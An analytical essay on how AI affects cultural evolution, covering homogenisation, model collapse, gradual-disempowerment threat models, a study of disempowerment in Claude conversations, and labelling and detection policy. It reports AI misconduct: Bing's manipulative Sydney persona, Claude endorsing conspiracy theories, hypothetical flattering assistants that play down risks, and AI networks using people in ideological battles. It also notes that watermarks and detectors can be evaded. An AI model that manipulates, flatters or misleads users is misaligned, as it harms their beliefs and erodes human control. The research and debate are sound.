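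Jiang and colleagues treated a similarity score above 0.8 as a sign of convergence. Schaeffer and colleagues found that 20 to 32 per cent of pairs exceeded that score even when the two answers to a prompt expressed different ideas. The original pairs exceeded it two to three times as often, so some real convergence remains. But nobody had collected human answers for comparison, and Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that the published evidence doesn't settle the question. They also found that changing the prompt reliably increased variety. In *IDEAFix* (2026), though, creative prompting made individual ideas more novel but left the ideas of different models close together.

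Dolezal and colleagues estimated the share of machine-written text in monthly samples of new websites and tested several common fears about its effects. In months with more AI text, the sites tended to be more similar in meaning (correlation 0.47, p = 0.004). Pages classed as AI-generated or AI-assisted were 33 per cent more similar to one another than other pages were. The researchers found no significant loss of stylistic variety (p = 0.17) or factual accuracy (p = 0.27), although 83 per cent of the Americans they surveyed believed that individual styles were disappearing.

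With only 33 months of data, a correlation has to reach about 0.34 to be statistically significant. The correlation for style was 0.24, in the direction people feared, so a modest loss could have gone undetected. The correlation for accuracy was in the opposite direction. The finding on meaning may also partly reflect where AI text appears. If it is concentrated in a few kinds of site, such as shops and marketing blogs, those pages would resemble one another partly because of their subjects.

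### Model collapse

AI systems can also lose variation when developers train them on the output of earlier systems. Shumailov and colleagues formalised this as model collapse, in which performance worsens with each round of training. As with drift among singers, a rare phrase can disappear by chance, and a model trained without it cannot recover it. Over several rounds, the output becomes more uniform.

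Later work has narrowed the claim. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) describes collapse as inevitable when models train only on synthetic data, but avoidable when each round of training includes enough fresh real data. The fresh data prevents collapse much as the new human tunes stop machine-made ones from taking over completely. Researchers still disagree about whether mixing real and synthetic data prevents collapse. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites several proofs of stability with enough real data and one result in which collapse persists despite it.

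Part of the disagreement is about how to define model collapse. *Context Collapse* (2026) cites a count of eight definitions in use. The strictest treats any increase in error as collapse, while others require rare cases to disappear or the usual benefit of more data to change. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) counts a model as collapsed only if its error is significantly larger than the same amount of natural data would give. A model that is slightly worse than it might have been would count as collapsed under the strictest definition but not under this one.

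*Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) tested a single round of training at large scale. Mixing rephrased web text with natural text did not degrade the models, but textbook-style synthetic text produced some of the predicted patterns. The study can't show what would happen over repeated rounds. Dolezal and colleagues add that it is still unknown whether collapse occurs only when a model trains on its own output or also when many different models train on one another's. The question matters in practice because a growing share of the web is machine-written, but developers can filter the text they collect, and people can keep using rare phrases that a model has lost.

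### Machines as a source of improvements

In the model by Zhong and colleagues, AI changes how well people learn, but every improvement comes from a human learner. If machines can also supply improvements that people then learn, the loss of human variation matters less. In the worked example, heavy AI use lowers growth by 0.24 points per generation compared with no AI. A machine that raised the best available skill by 2.4 points every ten generations would offset this loss, provided that people could learn from it as they learn from a person.

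In *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture*, Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues (2026) tested that proviso with 1,155 people. Players made ten moves through a network, gaining or losing points on each link. Players who avoided losses could earn at most 2,000 points, while those who accepted three small losses early on could reach links worth 400 points each and earn up to 2,650. People dislike losses, so they rarely tried this strategy. A learning algorithm found it in about five minutes by practising on 1,000 networks.

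The experiment had 30 populations, each with five generations of eight players. In half of them, three of the eight players in the first generation were machines. Later players saw the average scores of five players from the previous generation, chose one to learn from and watched that player's moves. They knew that some players might be machines, but not which ones. In the populations without machines, only one of 600 people discovered the strategy. In 9 of the 15 populations that began with machines, people were still using it in the last generation, although only the first had included machines. Between 30 and 50 per cent of players in each later generation of these populations could describe it in words.

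The other six populations lost it again. The average advantage of starting with machines also shrank, from about 405 points in the first generation of learners to about 229 in the fourth. Henrich's model would predict this when copying is imperfect and groups are small.

Brinkmann and colleagues chose the task after pilot studies in which people either found the strategy without help or could not learn it. The result therefore shows that people can preserve a machine's discovery under favourable conditions, but not how often they do. In an accompanying simulation, strategies that were hard to pass on died out, and so did good strategies when people couldn't tell who was doing well. Players in the experiment could see the scores, and 87 per cent of them chose the highest scorer, but singers have no such score for a ballad.

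Mathematics comes close to meeting these conditions, because others can check a proof. In 2026, AI systems produced mathematical results that people had not found. According to a note by Virginia Vassilevska Williams (October 2026), an internal Anthropic model produced a proof refuting two standard assumptions about how fast computers can solve certain problems, which she and her co-author Alman then simplified and strengthened. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Andreas Maier, November 2026) describes a faster method of multiplying large matrices that OpenAI published in October and outside researchers have since proved for themselves. In both cases the machine supplied a new variant and people learned enough from it to rework it, as Go players did after AlphaGo. These results make it hard to argue that AI only rearranges what people already know, at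 least where success can be checked.

Machines may also build on one another's work. In *TerraLingua* (2026), communities of AI agents reused and extended texts that other agents had left, and conditions that encouraged reuse produced more complex texts. An AI system judged how novel the texts were, so people might not have seen the same progress.

AI can also help culture accumulate without inventing anything. As knowledge grows, each generation has to put more effort into learning what is already known, and Alex Mesoudi's *Variable Cultural Acquisition Costs Constrain Cumulative Cultural Evolution* shows that this can limit further growth. *Mutual benefits of social learning and algorithmic mediation for cumulative culture* (Czaplicka, Baumann and Rahwan, 2024) models an algorithm that reduces this effort. Each of the model's 100 agents can use up to 1,000 units of effort. Inventing something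 takes 10 units, copying a neighbour takes 5 and accepting the algorithm's recommendation takes 1. The algorithm has access to everything that anyone has invented and recommends the best next step.

The agents always did best when they used both sources. With about one neighbour each, they earned most by turning to the algorithm about 70 per cent of the time, and the benefit of the algorithm fell as they gained more neighbours. Czaplicka and colleagues assume that the algorithm always recommends what is most useful to the agent, which an engagement-driven platform has less reason to do.

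Whether human skill grows along with the stock of discoveries depends on what people can learn from the machines. Brinkmann and colleagues contrast AlphaGo with AlphaFold, which predicts the structure of proteins better than any person can. Biologists use its predictions but have not so far gained a new intuition for how proteins fold. Brinkmann and colleagues suggest that if AI systems increasingly learn from one another, machine and human culture could split, with techniques accumulating that people can use but not understand.

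## Whether dominance amounts to disempowerment

Suppose one town sings only machine-made tunes for "The Two Brothers", knows they are machine-made and is happy with them. Another town sings only human tunes, but a company's software picked them for reasons the singers would reject. Measured by the share of tunes that are machine-made, as it has been so far, displacement is complete in the first town and absent in the second, yet the second may have less influence over its own culture. Inferring a loss of influence from machine dominance therefore requires an argument. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives the best-developed one.

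They start from the claim that the economy, the state and culture have served people fairly well. Deliberate effort, such as voting, boycotts, teaching and criticism, is part of the reason. The rest is that none of these systems could run without human work and thought, so each had to keep people alive and reasonably willing. Applied to culture, the argument has four premises:

1. Culture has served people tolerably because it needed them to make, choose and carry it.
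2. AI systems can replace people in all of these roles.
3. Selection will then follow ends other than people's.
4. People will be poorly placed to correct this.

The first premise rests on cultural group selection. Some cultural variants spread because they help the people who hold them, as a good recipe does. Others spread like parasites, by exploiting or coercing people. But a custom that badly damaged its community tended to vanish when that community lost to its rivals, which limited the harm.

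Earlier inventions such as the printing press and the camera left the limit in place because they still needed people to supply the ideas and pass them on. Kulveit and colleagues expect people to hand these roles to AI systems because the systems are cheap, tailor what they make, and offer patience and affection that many people cannot get enough of from one another. Once much of a society's conversation runs through AI, people who stay out are at a disadvantage, much like people who go to court without a lawyer.

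From then on, a variant could spread because it is easy for machines to process and reproduce. An early example is Sydney, a volatile and sometimes manipulative character that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and these texts became training data. Models from other companies could later adopt the same character after a few lines of prompting. AI could also speed up the search for variants that exploit human weaknesses, leaving people less time to develop what Kulveit and colleagues call cultural antibodies, such as the wariness of spam and addictive social media that took years to learn.

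They also do not expect the economy or the state to correct culture. Companies that profit from AI can pay to influence opinion, and a government strong enough to police culture gains power over citizens who may no longer be able to hold it accountable.

The mildest outcome Kulveit and colleagues describe is one in which human culture thrives but matters less. They compare it to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose artists have better tools and wider audiences than before while their cultures remain marginal within modern states. They do not consider this obviously bad in itself. They also describe two worse end states. In one, people become irrelevant to culture, which changes too fast and becomes too strange for them to understand or benefit from. In the other, culture harms people. Networks of AI systems use them as a resource in ideological battles, and doctrines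 that harm their followers survive because machines transmit them.

Irrelevance would show up as a falling human share, but a hostile culture could ruin people's lives even if they sang and wrote as much as ever. A hostile culture also requires a stronger third premise, because selection would have to work against people's interests, not just operate independently of them.

Sahoo (2026), in *Memetic Capture*, builds on this argument and divides the loss into three kinds. In production displacement, machine-made works take attention and income from human ones. In selection displacement, algorithms determine which works and ideas reach people. In participation displacement, which Sahoo considers the most profound, AI companions, tutors and debating partners replace the people with whom others work out what they value. Memetic capture has occurred when culture no longer mainly serves human flourishing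 or responds to human preferences, and people can no longer recognise that machines have displaced them. Sahoo argues that people notice when they lose a job or when their vote stops counting, but culture forms the preferences by which they would judge a change in culture, so the displacement itself keeps them from noticing it.

### Harmful customs before AI

Kulveit and colleagues concede that the old safeguard was far from perfect, since ideologies have driven people to murder, suicide and genocide. A small extension of the worked model, again only an illustration, gives an idea of how much harm the safeguard would let through. Suppose a custom has a content advantage s, and in each round it ruins a fraction u of the people who hold it before anyone can learn from them. Each round then multiplies its odds by (1 + s)(1 − u), so it spreads as long as

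u < s/(1 + s)

With s = 0.1, the limit is about 9 per cent, so a custom that is slightly catchier than its rivals can ruin one in twelve of its followers every round and still take over. Competition between whole communities would lower the limit, but that works slowly.

The limit also protects only the people who hold the custom. Legal discrimination, for example, harms other people, and the stories that justify it may help those who tell them. The first premise concerns humanity's survival as a host, so it does not restrain such a custom, with or without AI, and gives little protection to any particular group.

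It does identify something that machines could change. Let u be 0.5, so that the custom ruins half of its followers every round. With s = 0.1, each follower counts for 0.55 of a person without the custom, a disadvantage of 45 per cent, and the custom soon dies out. If machines persuade 9 per cent of learners to take it up in every round, the earlier formula for injection applies, and the custom settles at 0.09/0.45, or 20 per cent of the population. In this sense, an ideology could no longer depend on human hosts to survive. The example assumes, however, that people keep listening to the machines after seeing the custom ruin others who listened.

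### Who would do the choosing

People still do the vast majority of the reading and listening, which gives them influence over culture even if they make little of it. Tom Davidson relies on this in *thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, his rough notes on the argument. He accepts that culture has so far had to keep people economically productive and that AI would remove this constraint. But he argues that if people keep most of the wealth, they will dominate the demand for culture however much of it machines supply, and their instincts would make it hard to persuade them of an anti-human ideology. He adds that people exploited by AI content would visibly do badly and lose status, while others would copy those who flourished.

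The arithmetic of picking the best of many drafts partly supports him. Suppose that authors who have readers' interests at heart can produce 10,000 drafts, and that authors with some other aim can produce a million. If both sets of drafts vary equally in appeal, the best of the 10,000 lies about 3.9 standard deviations above average and the best of the million about 4.9. A hundredfold advantage in resources therefore adds about one standard deviation of appeal. A moderate preference for the better-intentioned work would cancel that advantage, provided readers came across both.

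However, Kulveit and colleagues point out that culture shapes preferences as well as reflecting them, so demand is not independent of culture. A rich person can spend money on whatever a stream of cheaply produced messages has led them to want.

Copying those who flourish is a form of success bias, and it requires time and someone to compare with. With a 20 per cent advantage and weekly rounds, a variant would take over in about a year. If the harm takes ten years to appear, hardly anyone will have lived without the variant by then, so there will be almost nobody better off to copy. Davidson's mechanism should therefore work well against content that wrecks people's lives within a month, but much less well against something like a slow decline in friendship or attention.

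Machine selection need not lead to harmful ends either. In Ghafouri and Ferrara's chains, a model writing for another AI turned most disgusted posts into hopeful ones, which is a distortion but hardly an attack. People have also noticed and suppressed Sydney, the clearest example of a variant suited to machines. AI companies now usually adjust their public models so that it doesn't emerge.

### Whether the loss would hide itself

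Sahoo's self-concealment claim would explain a lack of complaints, but it is hard to say what evidence would count against it. If people are content with a machine-made culture, it may have captured them, and if they object, the capture may be incomplete. The definition adds to the difficulty by excluding any displacement that people recognise. Sahoo presents Sydney as memetic capture on a very small scale, although newspapers reported on it within weeks.

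Many people notice and object, as the large majorities who want labels on AI music suggest. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) criticises accounts of gradual disempowerment for leaving such people out. Jedlička argues that the feedback in these accounts only reinforces disempowerment, whereas real societies interpret what is happening to them, organise and fight back. English textile workers broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and American screenwriters campaigned for rules on AI in 2023. Psychologists use the term reactance for the resistance people feel when something threatens their freedom. Jedlička also expects AI to spread at different speeds in different countries because their institutions differ. If so, people in one country could see what had happened in another.

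Objecting may not be enough. Jedlička grants that the direct effects of machine-breaking were often short-lived and that current protests are too small to halt the spread of AI. Kulveit and colleagues argue that those who resist the pressure to adopt AI will lose ground to those who adopt it. A better defence of Sahoo's claim is that today's objectors formed their tastes before generative AI existed, and their grandchildren will not have.

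But culture has always shaped the people who judge it. Kulveit and colleagues note that many earlier societies would have found the modern Western ideal of individual freedom wrong or incomprehensible. Few people would say that its spread disempowered everyone who adopted it. People have also repeatedly turned against customs they grew up with, which they could hardly have done if culture shaped all their preferences in the same direction.

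The claim is testable if it predicts who will stop objecting and how they will fare. Researchers could follow the same people for several years. Concealment would be a good explanation if objections faded fastest among the heaviest users of AI, if those users grew lonelier or worse informed by standards they had once accepted, and if some of them objected again after a few months without AI. If objections faded while people's lives went as well as before, the simpler explanation would be that they had found something they liked. Kulveit and colleagues allow for such a test, because they hold that one can study how a culture affects welfare even if that culture largely determines what people want.

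Davidson is a sceptic, but he sketches a version of the story that does not depend on the loss being undetectable. In it, companies sell assistants that flatter users and play down long-term risks, and users prefer them. A minority still wants the truth and can buy truthful assistants, but most people treat this group's warnings as attacks on their status. They also ignore rigorous studies showing that their assistants reason worse. An observer could document every step, starting with whether people like being misled.

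### Evidence from real conversations

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for disempowerment in 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude, held between 12 and 19 December 2025. Two of the four authors were at Anthropic, and the other two, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, had also worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*.

They call someone situationally disempowered to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements are not authentically her own, or her actions don't fit her values. In their example, a woman is deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An assistant could lead her to believe the forest is only degraded scrubland, pressure her into ranking economic needs above the forest, or draft a public comment for her that misstates her position. Losing a skill does not count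 in itself, so a sailor who has forgotten how to steer by the stars but has GPS is no less empowered. Deferring to someone doesn't count either, unless it leads to one of the three distortions.

A person's values are rarely clear from a transcript, so the team mainly measured potential, meaning whether a conversation could have had such an effect. A medical consultation has this potential too, since the doctor controls the treatment and much of what the patient understands about it. One Claude model screened out irrelevant conversations, and a stronger one rated the potential in the rest from none to severe. The stronger model also looked for signs that a distortion had actually happened, such as regret or a decision based on a false belief.

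| What the conversation could distort | Severe potential | Signs that it happened |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | 0.076% | 0.048% |
| Value judgements | 0.01% to 0.076% | None found |
| Actions | 0.01% to 0.076% | 0.018% |

Severe cases were rare, but at 100 million conversations a day, a rate of 0.076 per cent would mean 76,000 of them daily. Personal subjects carried far more risk than technical ones. About 8 per cent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for some kind of disempowerment, as did about 5 per cent of those on society and culture. In software development, which made up some 40 per cent of use, the figure was below 1 per cent.

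Rates this low are sensitive to classifier mistakes, as with detectors of AI text. The stronger model's ratings fell within one level of a human rater's more than 95 per cent of the time, but the scale has only four levels. If the model wrongly rated 0.05 per cent of harmless conversations as severe, such mistakes would account for about two thirds of the severe cases of belief distortion. Sharma and colleagues advise against treating their figures as precise. The count of actual distortions is probably too low, because people who come to regret something seldom return to the chat to report it.

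Distorted beliefs were mostly self-concealing, but at least some distorted actions were not. Most people who had adopted a false belief, such as a conspiracy theory that Claude had endorsed, showed no regret and went on believing it. People who had sent messages that Claude drafted for them often regretted it immediately, saying things like "it wasn't me". But regret was one of the main signs used to identify distorted actions, so the method would have missed most of those that people never regretted.

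In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe disempowerment potential received a higher proportion of approving ratings than average, as did those in which the user had adopted a false belief. This fits the first step of Davidson's story. Because developers use ratings in training, it also suggests how selection could come to follow something other than people's considered interests. But it could also mean, as Sharma and colleagues acknowledge, that people have a robust wish to defer.

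They then tested a preference model, a program that scores possible answers during training. When they used it to choose among as many as 32 answers to prompts designed to invite disempowering replies, the rate of such replies hardly changed. Developers' current methods may therefore neither reduce nor worsen the problem much.

Among the rated conversations, moderate and severe disempowerment potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The people who give ratings may have changed, and users may have become more willing to confide in Claude, so the rise is not proof that Claude became more harmful.

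These conversations are limited evidence about a whole culture. The study covers one company's product, examines each conversation in isolation and doesn't compare AI with human advisers, such as friends and astrologers, who also endorse false beliefs and tell people to end relationships. Sharma and colleagues say that gradual disempowerment could happen with or without much situational disempowerment. Someone may see her situation accurately and act on her own values, yet have no influence over how her society develops. They propose that the two could be linked through work. If teams of people and AI systems outcompete people working alone, and what the teams produce fits human values less well, important work could drift away from those values before any machine acts independently.

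For a culture, it also matters whether the distortions all point the same way. Suppose, for illustration, that every conversation had a 0.048 per cent chance of converting the user to one particular belief, and that nobody ever abandoned it. At one conversation a day, half of all users would hold the belief after about four years. The real distortions would not add up in this way, because they ranged from imagined surveillance to claims of divine identity and were more common among users who were vulnerable or emotionally attached to the assistant. An assistant that pushed every user slightly in the same direction could have a cumulative effect, but the team's scale would probably rate each instance as mild or not rate it at all.

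### Endorsement and reversal

Two tests help distinguish a loss of power from a change of taste. One is whether people would endorse the arrangement if they knew what the machines were doing and what the alternatives were. The other is whether people could reverse it if they changed their minds. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) uses something close to the second test, counting surviving people as permanently disempowered only if they have lost meaningful influence and have no realistic means of regaining it. People routinely delegate decisions while keeping the ability to change the rules. Davidson goes further and argues that handing decisions to AI systems that really serve people could increase people's effective control.

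Neither endorsement nor reversibility is a sufficient test alone. Endorsement is weak evidence if the culture shaped the people who endorse it, and reversibility matters in that case because it lets later generations disagree. But reversibility helps little if people are too misinformed to want a change.

Some readers might prefer machine-written novels even when they know a machine wrote them. These readers would endorse the arrangement, so they would not be disempowered under Sharma and colleagues' definition, even if human novels fell to 1 per cent of what people read. Sahoo also accepts that communities may legitimately choose AI culture, but calls this a tension without a clean resolution. Influence on these readers' taste is not in itself an objection, since schools and parents influence taste too, but it would become one if the readers rejected the influence on learning how it worked.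 For instance, a reader might discover that the system chose endings that left her anxious because anxious readers buy the sequel.

It is less certain whether these readers could go back. The old novels would still exist, but the skill of writing new ones might be lost if nobody had practised it for two generations. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (Sahoo, 2026) describes a similar decline in government, in which institutions that bypass human judgement to save time gradually lose the capacity for it, until people keep their votes and titles but can no longer contest a decision. Fiction should be easier to recover than government, because anyone can learn from the old novels and write a new one without permission.

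Conformity is another obstacle, because in the earlier model it kept a machine-made tune dominant after singers had turned against it. A determined minority might overcome this. Guilbeault and colleagues cite research in which coordinated preferences among a quarter of a population or less changed a cultural norm, although researchers still debate how large the minority must be.

Other readers enjoy the same novels only because they believe a person wrote them. They would not endorse the arrangement, but if title pages disclosed the use of AI, they could buy something else. As long as such labels exist and people trust them, these readers are at worst deceived in a way they can stop. If publishers do not disclose the use of AI, and detectors miss well-imitated prose as Pangram mostly did, readers cannot act on their preference for human authors and so lose some influence over what gets written.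 Sales figures would not show this loss, because every purchase would look like a preference for the machine-written book. A law or an industry rule could still reverse the loss, as long as somebody knows which books machines wrote.

Suppose people write and sing every song, but machines choose which ones anybody hears. This is Sahoo's selection displacement without production displacement. We can roughly measure each party's share of the choosing by counting how many times it halves the options. If a platform narrows 100,000 songs to 100 and a listener picks one of those, the platform has halved the options about ten times and the listener between six and seven times, so she still does about two fifths of the choosing. If the platform plays the next song automatically, she chooses only by skipping.

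Listeners might well endorse this if the system found songs they would have chosen themselves with unlimited time. They would be less likely to endorse a system that picked whatever kept them from closing the app. Most radio listeners had little say over the playlist either, so the fair comparison is with a station manager. However, the manager might answer a letter of complaint, and a dissatisfied town could start another station. One listener can escape an algorithm by switching it off, but a whole musical culture can escape only if songwriters have another way to reach an audience, and a platform that carries nearly all listening may have left them none. People could then lose control of their musical culture even if they had made all of it themselves.

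In the last case, AI systems write, perform and criticise for one another, while human culture continues with as many singers and listeners as before. The human share of everything made might fall below 1 per cent, but p, the copied share, would not change. Many people would probably endorse this or not care. Davidson sees nothing wrong with there being a great deal of culture that people can follow only with help or not at all.

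Bales distinguished three forms of disempowerment in 2024, as summarised in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026). AI systems can dominate people by exercising power over them, incapacitate them by undermining their ability to get what they want, or disenfranchise them by playing the key role in deciding humanity's future. A separate machine culture need not dominate or incapacitate people. It would still disenfranchise them if the AI systems that ran companies and drafted laws took their idea of a good decision from that culture, and nobody could overrule them. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* also describes how people might keep control of the things they care about without directly controlling AI systems. That would be enough here, but it depends on institutions outside culture. The comparison with Indigenous peoples suggests the same, since a flourishing tradition of song has not given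 those peoples control over the states they live in.

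## Interventions that change what spreads

A town that decided it had lost control of its songs would need a way to change which ones spread. Each option acts on a different quantity in the models, such as how much less people favour songs they know are machine-made, or how quickly new tunes arrive. That quantity largely determines what the option can achieve and how people can get around it.

### Labels and the tunes that escape them

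A label lowers the weight that learners give to a machine source. Suppose, as an illustration, that machine-made tunes for "The Two Brothers" have an advantage of s = 0.1 and that a label cuts copying by 30 per cent. If a detector catches a fraction f of them, their average weight relative to a human tune is

(1 + s)(1 − 0.3f)

This falls to 1 when f is 0.303, so the detector must catch at least 31 of every 100 machine-made tunes to remove the average advantage.

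The average is a good guide only if the detector's misses are random, so that a tune it misses in one round may be labelled in the next. But a detector run twice on the same recording will usually give the same result. Tunes missed once then keep their 10 per cent advantage in every round, while the odds of labelled tunes shrink by 23 per cent a round. The table shows what happens if machine-made tunes start with 10 per cent of the singers.

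| Machine-made tunes caught | Misses random in each round | Same tunes always escape |
|---|---|---|
| None | Majority after 23 rounds | Majority after 23 rounds |
| 31% | Down to 1% after about 1,040 rounds | Majority after 27 rounds |
| 90% | Down to 1% after 11 rounds | Majority after 47 rounds |
| 99% | Down to 1% after 9 rounds | Majority after 71 rounds |

Catching 31 per cent of machine-made tunes delays a machine-made majority by only about four rounds if the same tunes always escape. After ten rounds, the detector would recognise only about 1 per cent of the machine-made tunes still in circulation, because singers would have dropped most of the ones it can recognise. Labelling therefore selects for tunes that evade detection, even if nobody is trying to evade it.

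Uploaders who try to evade detection can easily do so by generating drafts until one passes. If a detector catches 90 per cent of a system's drafts, an uploader who can run the detector needs ten drafts on average. Wendel reports that Deezer now licenses its detector to other companies in the music industry. More services will then label the same tracks, but a track that passes on one service will also pass on the others.

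A 30 per cent cut is also larger than most experiments have found. Edelblum and Poe measured a 15 to 25 per cent drop in willingness to replay or share. With a drop of that size, the detector would need to catch between 36 and 61 per cent of machine-made tunes just to cancel the average advantage.

The main harm is to people whose work looks machine-made. A human tune mislabelled as machine-made is also copied 30 per cent less in every round. Over time, singers would drop human tunes that resemble machine ones, and machine tunes that resemble human ones would spread.

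### What European law now requires

The most important labelling law is Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026. The European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of certain AI systems* distinguish the duties of providers, which develop AI systems, from those of deployers, which use them. Providers must add machine-readable marks to what their systems generate. Deployers must tell people when content is a deepfake, or when it is AI-generated text on a matter of public interest that had no human review or editorial control.

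Systems already on the market before August had until 2 December to start marking their output. Providers that don't comply now risk a fine of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). The rule has covered older systems for only a few days, so it is too early to measure its effect on what people copy.

The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* offers companies a voluntary way to comply and includes an optional EU icon for visible labels. The law firm Reed Smith reports that the code has now been formally recognized as adequate. Companies that don't sign it must show that they meet the duties by other means.

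Anthropic has announced that future Claude models will watermark their text. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026), the method adds no hidden characters and nothing that identifies the user. Watermarking slightly shifts a model's choice of words, so some critics argue that it must make the writing worse. Kalina Bontcheva, who co-chaired the drafting of the code, replies that quality suffers only in very short texts, and puts the threshold at 200 tokens, or roughly 150 words. If shorter texts go unmarked, most jokes, captions and single verses of a ballad will not carry a watermark.

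For culture, the larger gap is that content can carry a mark only software can read, with no label for people. Such a mark does not change what a singer knows about a tune, and the duty to inform people covers little of what they sing or read for pleasure. For example, an original melody in an invented voice would probably count as neither a deepfake nor a text on a matter of public interest. The code also treats artistic, satirical and fictional works separately.

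A streaming service could read the mark and display it, but the law firm William Fry notes that companies that only pass on other people's AI content do not count as deployers. The guidelines only encourage them to preserve marks. Purely personal use is also exempt. The marking duty doesn't cover systems that only help with editing and don't substantially change what the user wrote, according to 凤凰网's Chinese news report *欧盟AI内容强制“打标”今起生效，未标记最高罚全球营收3%* (2026). The chatbot that improved a tenant's letter to her landlord might qualify for this exemption, depending on how much it rewrote.

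Enforcement has barely begun. According to the same report, the Polish office that opened on 28 October is the first national enforcement body in the EU, and officials are still drafting common technical standards for marks. Once the standards are finished, the law will probably work best against honest companies and careless users. Anyone who wants to remove a watermark from text can try having a model that doesn't add one rephrase it, and Dolezal and colleagues consider text watermarks easy to circumvent.

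### Proof of human origin

Dolezal and colleagues suggest verifying human work instead of detecting machine work. Creators would attach a cryptographic record of where a file came from, similar to those in the C2PA standard, and search engines and recommendation systems would favour files with such a record.

Certifying human tunes reverses the direction of selection. Suppose singers discount every tune without a certificate by 30 per cent, and machine-made tunes still have an advantage of 10 per cent. A certified human tune then has a weight of 1, against 0.77 for an uncertified machine-made one, so certified tunes displace the rest. Human tunes keep up on average if only 24 in every 100 are certified. That proportion grows as singers drop uncertified tunes, whereas a detector becomes less useful as the tunes it catches disappear.

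People could cheat by certifying a machine-made tune as their own. A recorder can sign a file to show when and where someone sang, but not who composed the melody. A machine-made tune with a false certificate would have a weight of 1.1 and would outcompete everything else. The scheme therefore suits photographs and live recordings better than melodies or novels, which a person can copy out by hand.

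It could also harm many of the people it is meant to help. An uncertified human tune would have a weight of only 0.7, less than an uncertified machine-made one. Uncertified human tunes would include "The Two Brothers" itself, as well as songs by people who must stay anonymous, people without the right equipment and everyone who died before the scheme began.

### Changing what people come across

A platform can reduce how often people hear machine-made work without changing their opinion of it. In the model, halving the chance that a singer hears a machine-made tune has the same effect on the tune's odds of spreading as a label that halves copying. Reducing exposure works even on singers who don't care who composed the tune.

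Deezer has gone further than most streaming services in limiting the spread of AI-generated music. Wendel reports that it kept more than 42 million AI-generated tracks out of its algorithmic recommendations and editorial playlists between January 2025 and August 2026. It has also labelled over 14 million albums. It plans to add a switch before the end of 2026 that removes AI-generated tracks, albums and the related artists from a user's search results.

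AI tracks get a low share of Deezer's streams, but this does not show that Deezer's policy of excluding them worked. New tracks by unknown musicians get few plays anyway, and many AI uploads may never have been meant for listeners. If AI tracks now get 2 per cent of streams, they might have got 6 per cent without the policy, or only 2.1 per cent. Their share before the policy is also unknown, because Deezer began detecting AI tracks at about the same time as it began excluding them.

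Deezer could settle the matter by leaving a random 1 per cent of newly detected tracks eligible for recommendation, with their labels on, and comparing their plays with those of excluded tracks from the same month. Another service could also run Deezer's detector on its own catalogue without acting on the results, which would show how AI tracks do when they remain eligible for recommendation. The switch will provide weaker evidence, because people who turn it on probably already listen to less AI music.

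Uploaders can evade exclusion from recommendations the same way they evade a label, and they have more to gain because a recommendation can be worth more than a good reputation. Deezer's detector recognises music from the most widely used generators, such as Suno and Udio, and the company can add others once it has examples. Deezer also says it has made progress on detecting music from generators it has no examples of. Music from a little-used generator may still go undetected for a while.

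The exclusion also affects some people whose tracks are wrongly flagged. Deezer receives roughly 90,000 tracks a day that are not fully AI-generated. If the detector wrongly flagged one in a thousand of these, about 90 a day would be excluded from recommendations, and their creators might notice only that they had few listeners.

Paste reports that Bandcamp has banned AI-generated tracks and that Tidal no longer pays for them. Withholding payment removes the motive for fraud without requiring anyone to judge the music's quality. But AI uploads to Deezer have kept rising even though it already withholds royalties for the fake plays it detects. This may be because an uploader who sends the same track to many services needs only a few of them to pay.

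### Limiting how much each account can post

A posting limit lowers the machine injection rate, m. Based on their Digico simulation, Bossens and colleagues recommend such limits and measures to stop one operator from running many accounts. They did not test a limit directly, but the AI agents in the simulation got a larger share of views when they could post more often than the humans.

Limits on posts per account need to be combined with checks on who runs each account, as an invented example shows. Twenty people each post one new tune a week to a town's website, and one operator posts 180 machine-made tunes, or 90 per cent of the total. A weekly limit of five tunes per account cuts the operator's share to 20 per cent. If the operator opens 35 more accounts and posts five tunes from each, the share returns to 90 per cent. The limit works only to the extent that the website can tell that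 the 36 accounts belong to the same operator.

A publishing limit slows machines only if it is close to what a person can produce. Amazon's limit of ten books a week still allows 520 a year, far more than almost any human author could write. A limit that low would also affect a choir uploading its archive or a newspaper with many reporters, so platforms would need exceptions, which machine operators would try to claim. Checking that each account belongs to a different person is more reliable, but it makes anonymous publishing harder.

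Limits on posting would probably protect people's attention more than their beliefs, since posting more often in Digico did not bring more humans to the extreme belief. Penalising agents for messages that differed from their own beliefs had some effect. In runs where agents gave more weight to high scorers, raising this penalty cut the share of humans at the extreme from 38 to 30 per cent. Bossens and colleagues recommend fact-checking tools such as X's community notes partly for this reason. However, an AI agent with a fixed extreme belief is not penalised for repeating it.

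### Paying people to create

Grants, wages and commissions could raise h, the rate at which people meet new human work. In the earlier example without preferences, with m at 6 per cent and h at 2 per cent, the human share settled at 25 per cent. Raising that share to half would mean tripling h. If machine output then doubled, h would also have to double to keep the share at half. A government that tried to defend a fixed share this way would have to pay for more human work whenever machine output grew, even though machine output is much cheaper to produce.

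Support for new human tunes may be more useful where people conform. In the conformist town with D = 0.2, machine-made tunes kept their majority after a takeover unless new human tunes exceeded about 2.4 per cent of what people heard. If the AI system stopped releasing tunes, a programme that held new human tunes at 3 per cent would restore a human majority after about 65 rounds. The programme could then end, because conformity would maintain that majority. If the system kept releasing tunes, the programme would have to be larger and might have to continue indefinitely.

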